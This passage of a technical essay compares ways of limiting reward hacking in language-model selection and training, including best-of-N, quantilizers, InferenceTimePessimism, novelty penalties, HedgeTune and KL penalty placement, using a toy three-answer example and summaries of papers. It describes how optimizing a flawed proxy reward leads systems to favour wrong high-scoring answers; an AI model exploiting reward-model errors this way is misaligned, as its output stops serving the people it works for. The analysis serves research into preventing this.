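| 1 | 0.010 | 0.583 | 0.573 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.699 | 0.650 |
| 16 | 0.149 | 0.745 | 0.596 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.890 | 0.256 |

The first few samples help because they replace A with B. By N = 5 the chance of returning A is only 8 per cent, and after that, extra samples mostly replace B with C.

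Best-of-N cannot make any answer more than N times as likely, so best-of-10 has the same worst-case bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. In the example the two also earn almost the same true reward, 0.632 and 0.630. Unlike q, N sets both the amount of computation and the amount of caution, so a designer who draws more samples also loosens the bound.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) calculates this loss as *regret*, the true reward of a comparison policy π* minus the algorithm's own. Two quantities from the analysis of χPO determine regret: the reward model's mean squared error, ε², and the average ratio π*/π_ref over answers drawn from π*, written C here.

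They first prove a limit on every selection algorithm, however many samples it draws. For any coverage value C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there is a problem on which the algorithm falls short by at least ¼ · √(C · ε²). When ε is 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.1 for C = 16 and at least 0.25 for C = 100. More computation cannot reduce it, because the algorithm lacks information about the true reward.

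For best-of-N, with rewards between 0 and 1 and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

C/N + √(N · ε²)

The first term reflects the risk that the samples contain nothing as good as what π* would produce, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss from reward hacking. Since best-of-N makes each answer at most N times as likely, the reward model's mean squared error on selected answers is at most Nε², and its average error is at most ε√N. For the policy that always answers B, C is 2.56 and ε is 0.1. The two terms are 0.51 and 0.22 at N = 5, and 0.03 and 1.00 at N = 100.

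The best compromise sets N near (C/ε)^(2/3), which is about 9 in the example, although the true reward there peaks at 5. Even with this choice of N, the bound shrinks more slowly than the theoretical limit as the reward model improves. Making ε eight times smaller divides the limit by eight but best-of-N's bound only by four. Huang and colleagues show that this gap is real, because for every N there are problems on which best-of-N does as badly as its bound.

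Best-of-N with a well-chosen N does match the limit, up to a logarithm, when the largest ratio π*/π_ref is close to the average ratio. This happens when answers are either right or wrong and π* picks evenly among the right ones. It also happens in the three-answer example, where a policy that always answers B has only one ratio.

### Pessimism at inference time

Huang and colleagues' own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, gives the two jobs of N to separate settings. N controls computation and β controls caution. It applies the chi-squared penalty that χPO uses in training, but only by accepting or rejecting samples:

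1. Draw N answers from the reference policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Find the threshold λ at which max(0, (r − λ)/β), averaged over these answers, equals 1.
3. Give every answer the weight w = max(0, (r − λ)/β), so that answers scoring below λ get a weight of zero.
4. Draw new answers one at a time, accepting each with probability w divided by the largest possible weight, (1 − λ)/β.
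5. Return the first accepted answer. If N draws produce none, return one further draw whatever its score.

With β = 0.1 and a large sample, λ is 0.483 in the example. The weights are 0.17 for A, 2.17 for B and 5.17 for C, so the algorithm accepts A 3 per cent of the time, B 42 per cent of the time and C always. It needs about five draws on average. C makes up only 5 per cent of the final answers because it is rarely drawn, and the true reward is 0.643. Increasing N further barely changes these figures, whereas the true reward of best-of-N would approach zero.

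The KL solution at β = 0.1 answers C 30 per cent of the time. That comparison favours the chi-squared penalty, because β is scaled differently in the two formulas. A fairer test adjusts β in the KL penalty until both solutions have the same expected proxy reward, here 0.695. This happens at a β of about 0.14, where the KL solution answers C 14 per cent of the time and earns a true reward of 0.557, still well below 0.643.

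The chi-squared version also needs fewer draws. Its weights can rise only in proportion to 1/β, so it needs roughly 1/β draws, or ten at β = 0.1. Imitating the KL solution by rejection sampling can take e^(1/β) draws, or about 22,000 at the same β.

InferenceTimePessimism reaches the theoretical limit, up to a constant, if the designer sets β to ε/√C. In the example, this makes β 0.0625 and gives a true reward of 0.650, no better than best-of-5. The algorithm does protect against drawing too many samples, which matters because the best N may differ from prompt to prompt and the designer can't determine it from the proxy scores. However, the designer still has to choose β without knowing C or ε.

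Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied both methods to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a small language model, Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the model's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +0.9 | −5.6 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | +5.6 | +4.1 |
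| Llama (3 billion) | +12.0 | +12.1 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +12.4 | +13.1 |

Only the first difference is clearly larger than the margin of error. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism because it used its best β while best-of-N used a fixed, very large N. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gaps are small because these answers are either right or wrong, and best-of-N is nearly optimal in such cases. They expect a larger gap where graders also judge the reasoning.

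### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes InferenceTimePessimism as too conservative. Its penalty applies to the whole distribution, so it discourages every departure from the reference policy, even where the reward model is likely to be right. The alternative is to lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar and then run ordinary best-of-N.

The method measures unfamiliarity by prediction error. It trains a small second network on ordinary answers from the language model to predict the internal activations of one layer of the reward model. This network predicts well on text like its training data and badly on other text. The selection rule subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward.

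The developers trained the predictor only on GSM8K answers, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (other reasoning tasks). The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 512 samples.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
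| Both | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, combining the penalty with the reward works better than using either alone, even when the reward model is used at its best N, where it scored 79.3 per cent. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty does better without the reward. According to the paper, this is because the reward model fails on problems much harder than its training data and scores answers by surface features. Its accuracy on BigBench-Hard fell from 17.3 per cent at the best N to 1.7 per cent at N = 512, so including its scores makes the selection worse.

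The three-answer example shows when this should happen. Choosing by familiarity alone always returns A when A is among the samples, and earns 0.5. Adding the reward helps because the reward model correctly ranks B above A. If B's true reward were 0.3 instead of 0.7, A would be the best answer, and any weight on the reward large enough to change the choice would make the result worse. The penalty alone therefore does best when the reward model misranks familiar answers as well as strange ones. Part of the gain may also come from formatting, since in the paper's case study the penalty favours answers that present the final result in the required form.

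The right weight for the penalty depends on how far the designer can trust the reward. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 samples was 72.5 per cent with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0 per cent with a weight of 0.8. The prediction target also matters. When the second network predicted the outputs of a random network, a standard technique in robotics and games, accuracy at 512 samples was at most 74.9 per cent. Larger predictors matched the reward model's activations more closely but selected worse answers, apparently because they also learned to predict the activations for unfamiliar text.

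### Finding the point where more search does harm

A designer can also keep the selection rule and look for the N at which the true reward peaks. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) call this point the *hacking threshold* in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They prove that as N grows, the expected true reward under best-of-N either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, so if it rises and then falls, it has a single peak.

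Their method, HedgeTune, needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, for example from human experts or from a judge model too expensive for everyday use. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile u, so that 0.99 means a score above 99 per cent of the reference policy's answers. The winner of N samples has a percentile with density N · u^(N−1). Setting the derivative of the expected true reward to zero gives

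∫ r_true(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. In the example A occupies the percentiles up to 0.6, B those from 0.6 to 0.99, and C the rest. The solution is N = 5.34, which rounds to the true peak of 5.

HedgeTune can also set the temperature of *soft best-of-N*, which draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward. In a test with artificial errors in the top 5 per cent of proxy scores, a well-chosen temperature raised the true reward by about 10 per cent over ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. Khalaf and colleagues then trained small reward models on noisy preference labels. In cases where the true reward rose and then fell under best-of-N, soft best-of-N could keep it at its peak as N grew. The best setting was to ignore the proxy when it was always at odds with the true reward.

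Wang and colleagues extend the idea to several language models and reward models at once. They give each model a weight and adjust the weights using a small number of true scores. A weight can become negative, so a reward model that reliably prefers bad answers can still be useful.

Calibration works only if the sample contains the errors that a larger search would find. A random set of 100 answers from the reference policy has a 37 per cent chance of containing no C. HedgeTune would then be calibrated on only A and B, and its results would imply that more samples always help. *Embedded Agency* argues more generally that some proxy failures appear only under strong optimization, so a proxy's success under weak optimization is limited evidence that it will succeed under stronger optimization. A threshold averaged over many prompts can also be wrong for a particular prompt.

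### Judging answers by win rate

Block, a co-author of the regret analysis, later reconsidered its conclusion about best-of-N. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that expected true reward is often the wrong measure. Raters usually compare pairs of answers instead of giving each one a numerical reward. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten changes its squared error but not the answers best-of-N chooses.

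They instead use the *win rate*, the probability that the selected answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's error as the probability that it misorders two answers from the reference policy. In the example, this error is 2 · 0.01 · 0.99, or about 0.02, because the reward model misorders a pair only when exactly one answer is C.

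By this measure, best-of-N with the right N is optimal in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier result relied on rare answers with very high true rewards, which can greatly change an average but can win only a few more comparisons.

Best-of-N can still lead to reward hacking. In the example, its win rate rises from 0.50 at N = 1 to 0.74 at N = 7, then falls to 0.30 at N = 100. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers and returning a random one from the top N/M, for a fixed M. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. With M = 5 and N = 1,000, it picks from the top 200 answers, returns C about 5 per cent of the time and has a true reward of about 0.665, whereas best-of-1,000 almost always returns C. Extra samples only make the result more precise. The method needs no threshold λ or rejection step, though the designer must still choose M.

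They also prove that the chi-squared rule can be worse than their own rule by any factor when measured by win rate. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' guarantee, which concerns expected reward.

Which measure to use depends on how much the size of a failure matters. If C's true reward were −100 instead of 0, best-of-7 would still have a win rate of 0.74, but its expected true reward would be −6.1, compared with −0.4 for the reference policy. Win rate suits comparisons of writing style, where it matters little whether a losing answer is slightly worse or much worse. It is a poor guide when caution is meant to prevent rare and serious harm.

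### A different rule for each prompt

Hsu and colleagues look for a compromise between bold rules such as best-of-N and cautious ones such as InferenceTimePessimism. Their method, Best-of-Tails, decides how cautious to be from the proxy scores of the answers to each prompt. An answer with reward r gets the weight

[1 + (α − 1) · r/λ]^(1/(α−1))

where λ is now a temperature. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes the exponential of the KL solution. At α = 2 it rises in a straight line with the reward, as under a chi-squared penalty.

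The method sets α by estimating how closely the top scores cluster near the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if many answers score near the maximum and light-tailed if few do. "Heavy-tailed" has a different meaning in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, where scores have no upper limit. Hsu and colleagues argue that α should be close to 2 for heavy-tailed scores, because errors at the top are then the main danger, and close to 1 for light-tailed scores, because an overly cautious rule would miss the few excellent answers.

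Suppose C's proxy reward were 0.99, just below the maximum, and the designer drew 100 answers. With the paper's suggested settings, α is about 1.77, near the cautious end, if the sample contains one C. If it contains none, α is 1, which does no harm because there is no C to select. But α would be the same even if C were truly the best answer, because the method uses only proxy scores.

Hsu and colleagues tested samples of up to 1,024 answers on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. True reward eventually fell with best-of-N and soft best-of-N, and stopped improving early with InferenceTimePessimism. With Best-of-Tails, it peaked higher than with InferenceTimePessimism and did not later decline. At α = 2, the formula may be more cautious than necessary because it omits the threshold that InferenceTimePessimism subtracts from each score. In the three-answer example,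 no temperature raises the true reward above 0.585 at that setting. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the tail estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and that the method adds settings to tune.

### What selection costs

A trained policy answers with one generation, while best-of-16 needs sixteen generations and sixteen reward scores for every request. The cautious rules also need many samples. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any selection algorithm needs at least about 1/ε samples to reach the theoretical limit. Because ε is smaller for a better reward model, getting the full benefit of a better model takes more samples, about 10 when ε is 0.1 and 100 when it is 0.01. The novelty penalty adds two network passes for each candidate, which take about as much compute as scoring it.

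The other drawback is that selection does not correct the weights. The model in the example still produces C in 1 per cent of its samples, and anyone who runs it without the selector will see those answers. Selection also cannot reliably supply answers that the model rarely writes. If B had a reference probability of 0.001, even 1,000 draws would have a 37 per cent chance of missing it, whereas training could make it common. Developers can train a model to imitate the answers that best-of-N selects, which avoids drawing N samples for each request but also puts the selector's mistakes into the weights.

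## Are the placements mathematically the same?

Some methods put caution in different places but are designed to produce the same policy. InferenceTimePessimism, for example, uses sampling to reach the policy that χPO approaches through training. Such equivalences hold for a single decision with exact calculations, but they can fail when one decision leads to another or when training relies on estimates from samples. A designer therefore can't always choose a placement purely for convenience.

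### Turning a penalty into a reference policy

One equivalence concerns *policy iteration*, an algorithm that alternates between estimating the Q-values of the current policy (evaluation) and shifting the policy towards actions with higher Q-values (improvement). *Soft* policy iteration adds a bonus in both steps for the policy's entropy, H(π), which is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly.

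Goo and Niekum (2022), in *Know Your Boundaries*, prove that subtracting a penalty p(s, a) from the Q-values in both steps of soft policy iteration is equivalent to adding a KL penalty to ordinary policy iteration. The reference policy for that KL penalty is

π_p(a|s) = exp(−p(s, a)) / Σ exp(−p(s, a′))

To see why, let Z(s) be the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Then log π_p equals −p − Z, and for any policy π

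E[Q] − KL(π ‖ π_p) = E[Q − p] + H(π) − Z(s)

where the averages are over actions drawn from π. The left side is the KL-regularized objective. The right side is the soft objective with penalized Q-values, minus a term that doesn't depend on the policy, so the same policy maximizes both. For a KL penalty of strength β, the entropy bonus is multiplied by β and the penalty in the formula for π_p is divided by β.

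In the three-answer example, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 is the same as adding an entropy bonus of strength 0.1 and lowering each answer's reward by 0.1 · log(1/π_ref).

| Answer | Proxy reward | Charge | Penalized reward | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.121 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.580 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.299 |

The KL-regularized solution gave these same probabilities earlier. The charges are also close to the margins for scarce labels, which were 0.06, 0.08 and 0.50. The theorem converts those margins to a reference policy of 0.535 for A, 0.458 for B and 0.007 for C, which is close to the real one.

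The match depends on C being rare and also having few labels. If C had fifty labels, its margin would be 0.07, which corresponds to a reference probability of 0.34, but its actual reference probability would still be 0.01. By the theorem, a designer can write either kind of caution in either form, but the two can still be based on different evidence.

Goo and Niekum use the theorem to compare methods by the penalty each one applies. MOPO still penalizes simulator uncertainty, and CQL still applies a multiple of π/π_data − 1, where π_data is the policy that collected the data. A KL penalty towards π_data becomes −log π_data. The CQL and KL penalties become infinite for actions that π_data never takes, but MOPO's can stay finite.

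Goo and Niekum argue that a penalty based on frequency can discourage good actions that are rare in the data. They propose no penalty for actions that the data policy takes with at least some minimum probability, and an infinite penalty for the rest. In the example, a minimum of 0.05 rules out C and leaves A and B unpenalized. With the same entropy bonus of 0.1, the policy then chooses B with probability 0.88, and its true reward is 0.676, compared with 0.467 under the KL penalty. Here the choice of penalty matters more than the stage at which a designer applies it. The method needs a good estimate of how often the data policy takes each action, which Goo and Niekum get by training a generative model to imitate the data.

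The theorem has a further condition when there is more than one state. Suppose every action in a familiar state has a penalty of 0.1, and every action in an unfamiliar state has a penalty of 1. Then π_p is uniform in both states, and a KL penalty treats them alike. Subtracting the penalties from the Q-values, however, lowers the unfamiliar state's value by 0.9 more than the familiar state's. The term Z(s) cancels this difference in the theorem, and Goo and Niekum omit Z(s) only when it is nearly the same in every state. A penalty like MOPO's can therefore steer a policy away from a whole region of states, which a reference policy cannot do if it only compares actions within a state.

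### An adversary who alters the reward

A second result connects caution in the policy with caution in the reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that a KL-regularized policy is the best response to an imaginary adversary who changes the rewards. For one step, with Δ(y) as the amount that the adversary subtracts from the reward of answer y,

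E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = min over Δ of E[r − Δ]

where the averages are over answers drawn from π. The adversary can choose any changes for which the average of exp(Δ/β) under the reference policy is at most 1. Large cuts to common answers quickly exceed this limit, while cuts to rare answers use little of it. A larger β gives the adversary more freedom.

The adversary's worst choice is Δ = β · log(π/π_ref). Against the KL-regularized solution with β = 0.1, it produces these rewards:

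| Answer | Proxy reward | Adversary's change | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.16 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.7 | −0.04 | 0.66 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.34 | 0.66 |

The rewards become equal because the policy is at an equilibrium of the game, where no change of policy would earn more. Brekelmans and colleagues also show this in a small grid world with a rewarded goal and water to avoid. In a square next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the rewards for moving towards the water. Their analysis covers a family of penalties, including the chi-squared penalty, which limits the adversary differently.

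*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a more general version for problems with many steps. The adversary can choose any reward function but incurs a penalty for departing from the original, and the form of regularization determines that penalty. The regularized policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the reward the adversary chooses.

Husain and colleagues extend this result to value estimates. Under a technical condition, the regularized problem has the same optimal value as the problem of finding Q-values that are low in the starting state and nearly satisfy the Bellman equation. The penalty for violating the equation has the same mathematical form as the adversary's penalty for changing the reward. Under that condition, penalizing the policy, planning for a worst-case reward and tolerating some Bellman error are three ways to describe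 the same problem.

This is the strongest argument that the placements are the same, but a designer who calculates the worst-case reward and trains on it may not get the regularized policy. In the table above, all three answers earn 0.66 after the adversary's changes, so a policy that always answers C does as well as any other. The regularized policy is one of many optimal policies for the altered reward, but it is the only optimal policy in the original game.

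The adversary behind the KL penalty also has no information about labels. Hahami and colleagues derived their corrected reward from an adversary too, but theirs can change a score only within the designer's uncertainty about it. If the designer were certain that C deserved 1.0, their adversary would leave the score unchanged, while the KL penalty's adversary would still subtract 0.34.

The match between a KL penalty and a worst-case reward also doesn't mean that the adversary can choose the true reward. The regularized policy earns at least 0.66 under any reward the adversary can choose, but its true reward is 0.467. The real error lowers C by 1 and leaves A and B unchanged. The adversary cannot do this at any β, because it must offset every cut with an increase elsewhere. Allowing for the real error weakens the guarantee to 0.12 at β = 0.1. At β = 1 the guarantee is 0.57, close to the true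 reward of 0.580.

### When one choice leads to another

Suppose a system starts in a state where it can choose "safe", which gives a reward of 0.6, or "go", which leads to a second state. In the second state, the usual action makes up 99 per cent of the data and gives a reward of 0.3. A rare action makes up the other 1 per cent and has a proxy reward of 1.0 but a true reward of 0. There is no discounting, and the system chooses whichever first option looks better.

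With a KL penalty of strength 0.152, the policy in the second state takes each action about half the time. Its average proxy reward is 0.65 and its true reward is 0.15. The divergence from the data is 1.61, so the penalty is 0.25.

A designer can use this penalty only to shape the policy in the second state, or can also subtract it from the value passed back to the start.

| Where the penalty counts | Apparent value of "go" | First choice | True reward |
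|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 0.65 | Go | 0.15 |
| Policy and value | 0.40 | Safe | 0.60 |

The policy in the second state is the same in both rows, but the first choice differs because only the second method passes the penalty for later departures back to earlier decisions. If a KL penalty of the same strength also applied to the first choice, and the two options were equally common in the data, the difference would be smaller, with true rewards of 0.34 and 0.50.

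Goo and Niekum's theorem still holds here, because it compares algorithms that apply a penalty in the same steps. Subtracting a divergence penalty from the value is also a form of caution in the reward, because subtracting the penalty from the reward at every step gives the same result. Caution in decoding has the same weakness as the approach in the first row. If a filter blocked the rare action only after training, the system could already have learned to choose "go", and would then earn 0.3 instead of 0.6.

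Passing the penalty back is not always better. If the rare action's true reward equaled its proxy reward, "go" would earn 0.65, and the method in the second row would give up 0.05 by choosing "safe".

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) tested both versions in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In their framework, BRAC, they call the first *policy regularization* and the second a *value penalty*. They used four simulated robots, with five datasets of a million recorded steps each for every robot. Partly trained policies produced the data, with different kinds of random noise added to their actions.

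The value penalty did slightly better in most cases, and this held across four ways of measuring the distance from the data, but it was slightly more sensitive to its settings. An otherwise similar algorithm with neither penalty failed on three of the four robots, so using a penalty mattered much more than where it was applied.

Wu and colleagues chose the learning rate and penalty strength by testing the resulting policies in the simulators. They also found that the learned Q-values were a poor guide to the best settings. The value penalty's small advantage might therefore disappear for a designer who has only offline data and has to guess the penalty strength.

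Li, Yang and Luo (2020) had more trouble with the value penalty in *FOCAL*. They trained systems to adapt to new tasks using only recorded data from related ones. When a four-legged robot called Ant had to run forwards or backwards, they had to set the value penalty's strength to a million. The penalty produced very large negative Q-values and exploding gradients in the value network, although training eventually converged. With policy regularization on a walking robot, a strength of 50 was enough, and the Q-values settled near the true return of about 200.

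A value penalty can produce such numbers because it adds up over time. At a penalty strength of a million, a divergence of only 0.01 subtracts 10,000 at each step. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the total penalty approaches a million, thousands of times the return the network is supposed to predict. Policy regularization applies the penalty only when it updates the policy, so the Q-values remain estimates of the actual return.

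The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Wu and colleagues searched for good penalty strengths on single tasks, while Li and colleagues compared different robots and kept the value penalty for Ant. Without any penalty, a competing method's Q-values on Ant exceeded 100 billion. The results suggest that a value penalty works well at moderate strengths but can become unstable when a task needs a very strong one.

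### Reward or loss in language model training

Developers face a similar choice when they train a language model with a KL penalty. They can subtract an estimate of the divergence from the reward, as RLHF with PPO usually does, or add it to the loss, as GRPO does. Both methods are supposed to optimize the same objective, but they can change the model differently.

Nobody can calculate the exact divergence over all possible answers, so developers estimate it from the tokens that the model generates. Shah and colleagues compare two common estimators. With ρ as the token's reference probability divided by its current probability, they are

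K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Both estimators have the correct average, and K3 usually varies less. But training depends on the gradient, the direction in which the penalty pushes the model's parameters. The true gradient of an average has two parts, because changing the parameters changes both the estimate for each answer and how often the model gives that answer. Putting an estimator in the loss contributes only the first part, while putting it in the reward contributes only the second.

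| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable training | Zero gradient on average, sometimes unstable |
| K3 | Biased gradient, training collapses | Biased gradient, stable training |

K1 works in the reward because the part of the gradient that this placement leaves out averages to zero. In the loss, K1 contributes only that part, so it adds noise without restraining the policy.

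The three-answer example shows how K3 can go wrong when used in the reward. If each answer is a single token and the policy is the KL-regularized solution with β = 0.1, K1 is −1.60 for A, 0.40 for B and 3.40 for C, while K3 is 2.36, 0.07 and 2.43. Both average 1.05 under the policy. K1 gives A a bonus because the policy now chooses it less often than the reference policy does, and this bonus raises A's probability. K3 penalizes A almost as much as C. In the reward, that penalty makes A even rarer, which increases the penalty the next time A appears.

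The usual penalty averages log(π/π_ref) over the trained policy's answers. K3 in the loss also pulls each token's distribution towards the reference policy, but its gradient is that of the *forward KL divergence*, which averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's tokens. This divergence mainly penalizes a policy for dropping things that the reference policy does often, and penalizes it less for making a rare answer common.

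In the example at β = 0.1, the usual KL optimum gives C a probability of 0.30, and the forward KL optimum gives it 0.75. Part of this gap arises because β means different things in the two formulas. If β is adjusted so that both have an average proxy reward of 0.765, the forward version still answers C 41 per cent of the time, and its true reward is 0.36, compared with 0.47 for the usual version.

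The placements also differ in how they treat early tokens. A penalty in the reward also penalizes a token for the departures that come after it, whereas K3 in the loss penalizes each token only for its own departure. As in the two-step example, the first token of an answer may commit the model to a line of reasoning in which it later departs sharply from the reference policy. Only the penalty in the reward discourages that first token.

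Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. They used four penalty strengths between 0.05 and 1. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every strength. K1 in the loss was unstable at some strengths, and with Llama it was unstable at all but one.

The two stable combinations were K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, and K1 in the reward did better on every test. With Qwen at β = 0.05, its relative advantage averaged 6.21 per cent on mathematics tests and 19.06 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology, which the training had not covered. With Llama, the advantage was larger in mathematics (15.94 per cent) than in the sciences (3.65 per cent). The benefit for unfamiliar subjects may therefore depend on the model.

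In another test with Qwen, Shah and colleagues put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives a correct gradient for both K1 and K3. Both versions beat K3 in the loss alone. K1 in the reward did best in mathematics, and K3 in both places did best in the sciences. These results suggest that the accuracy of the gradient matters more than the placement. Shah and colleagues also tracked the models' entropy and divergence but could not explain the gap between the two stable methods.

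These experiments provide little evidence about caution, because an automatic checker compared each final answer with the correct one, so the reward had few errors for the model to exploit. Larger values of β generally lowered scores, and on a separate code-reasoning task the model trained without a KL penalty did best. The results show how to apply a KL penalty without harming training, but not which version best protects against a faulty reward.

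### The case against a penalty in the reward

*ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains models to reason about images and text with a KL penalty only in the loss, on the grounds that a penalty in the reward increases the variance of training. In GRPO, such a penalty adds noise from the KL estimates to every comparison between answers in a group.

The usual form of GRPO makes this worse by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct, and the KL penalty reduces their rewards from 1 to 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.996. After the division, their advantages range from 1.34 to −1.34. In a group with two correct and two incorrect answers and no penalty, the advantages are only 1 and −1. A tiny difference in divergence can therefore affect the update more than the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer.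 A penalty in the loss isn't rescaled this way, so it keeps the strength the developer chose.

This objection doesn't apply equally to every algorithm. Shah and colleagues' main experiments used a method that compares each answer with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. Their results therefore don't show that K1 in the reward would still work better in ordinary GRPO, which does. The noise also disappears at the exact KL-regularized optimum, where subtracting β times K1 gives every answer the same reward, as in the table of the adversary's changes, so all the advantages are zero.

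Chen and colleagues put a KL penalty in the loss and relaxed it at points where the model was uncertain how to continue. They report that this raised average accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over plain GRPO on four visual mathematics benchmarks. They didn't test the same penalty in the reward, so the result supports their version of the penalty but doesn't show whether it works better in the loss or the reward.

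*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a reasoning model's behaviour into writing an answer and deciding whether to stop or try again. It raises the concern that a penalty summed over tokens restrains the writing far more than the decision, because the penalty grows with the length of the answer while the decision counts as one action. If the penalty is 0.01 per action, a 300-token answer receives a total penalty of 3 and the decision receives 0.01.

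Zhao and colleagues prove this for a penalty in the reward, but any method that penalizes the divergence of a whole answer has the same imbalance, because that divergence is the sum of the divergences of its tokens. Averaging over tokens in the loss would reduce the imbalance but also change the objective. Zhao and colleagues' experiments compare reinforcement learning with supervised training on multiplication problems, so they do not test one placement of the penalty against another.

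### An experiment that could settle it

To isolate the effect of placement, researchers would need to hold the divergence, the estimator and the optimizer fixed. If they used short answers from a small vocabulary, they could calculate the divergence and its gradient exactly instead of estimating them. They could then compare the placements at equal distances from the reference policy, because the same β can have different effects in different formulas. Running GRPO with and without division by the standard deviation would show how much of any difference comes from Chen and colleagues' variance problem.

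The tasks would also need a faulty proxy and a known true reward. In one set of tasks, the proxy's errors would affect a single decision, and in another, an early choice would lead to a state where the proxy is wrong, as in the two-step example. If a penalty in the reward did better only on the second set, the likely reason would be that it penalizes early choices for later departures. If exact gradients removed the reward penalty's advantage on both sets, the differences that Shah and colleagues measured would probably come from the estimators, and developers could choose the placement that is easiest to run.

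## What each placement guarantees, and from what data

Some convergence proofs show how fast an optimizer reaches the best policy for the reward it receives, which may be a bad policy under the true reward. Others show how close that policy comes to the best one for the true reward as the data grow. Caution affects both, but only the second kind of proof covers mistaken scores such as C's.

### How fast the optimizer reaches its target

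With a fixed penalty, repeated backups still converge to the same value estimates from any starting point. Suppose two sets of estimates differ by at most 1. A backup adds the same reward to both, subtracts the same penalty from both and multiplies the next state's value by the discount factor γ, so they then differ by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 backups reduce any initial error to at most a hundredth of its size.

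This argument can fail when the penalty depends on the estimates. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, considers penalties based on how much the value of the next state varies. If an action has few samples, raising the value of one high-value next state can increase the penalty by more than it increases the average. This lowers the action's estimate, and the backups may not converge. Liu restores convergence by using the larger of the variance penalty and a penalty based on the number of samples.

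A KL penalty helps policy gradients in a different way. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.3, ordinary gradient updates with step size 1 take about 180 steps to reduce the worse answer's probability to 1 per cent, 1,700 to reach 0.1 per cent and 17,000 to reach 0.01 per cent. Progress slows because each step reduces that probability in proportion to its square. After t steps, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/t.

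Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.1 towards the equal starting probabilities has the same effect as adding an entropy bonus. The optimal policy then gives the worse answer a probability of 4.7 per cent. Near that optimum, the remaining error shrinks by about 0.9 per cent per step, so each tenfold reduction takes another 250 steps. Without the penalty, each tenfold reduction takes ten times as many steps as the last. With the penalty, *natural* policy gradient, which rescales the update to remove the slowdown near extreme probabilities, shrinks the error by 10 per cent per step and needs only 22 steps for a tenfold reduction. With step size s, it multiplies the error by 1 − sβ at each step, so a weaker penalty means slower convergence.

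The faster method converges to a different target, which can be wrong. In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, it converges just as fast to a policy that answers C 30 per cent of the time. The value estimates in the corridor example also converge, but to an overestimate of 5.

### Why a KL penalty can make data go further

Theorists usually measure a learned policy by its *regularized shortfall*, which is the highest score any policy can get on the KL-regularized objective with the true reward, minus the learned policy's score. At β = 0.1 (η = 10), the best policy in the example answers A with probability 0.17, B with probability 0.83 and C almost never. It earns a true reward of 0.666, compared with 0.467 for the policy trained on the proxy. The proxy-trained policy's regularized shortfall is 0.26.

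This shortfall equals β times the KL divergence of the learned policy from the regularized optimum. An error of size e in an answer's reward changes the logarithm of its relative probability by e/β. For small errors, the divergence grows with the square of that change, so the shortfall is roughly proportional to e²/β. Random errors in averages shrink as 1/√n for n labels, so the shortfall shrinks as 1/n. Halving it then takes twice the data, compared with four times the data at a 1/√n rate.

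### KL-PCB

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, proposed an algorithm called KL-PCB that obtains this faster rate when the data cover only one good policy. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, sharpened the analysis for problems with a finite list of answers. Their version has three steps:

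1. Average the labels for each answer.
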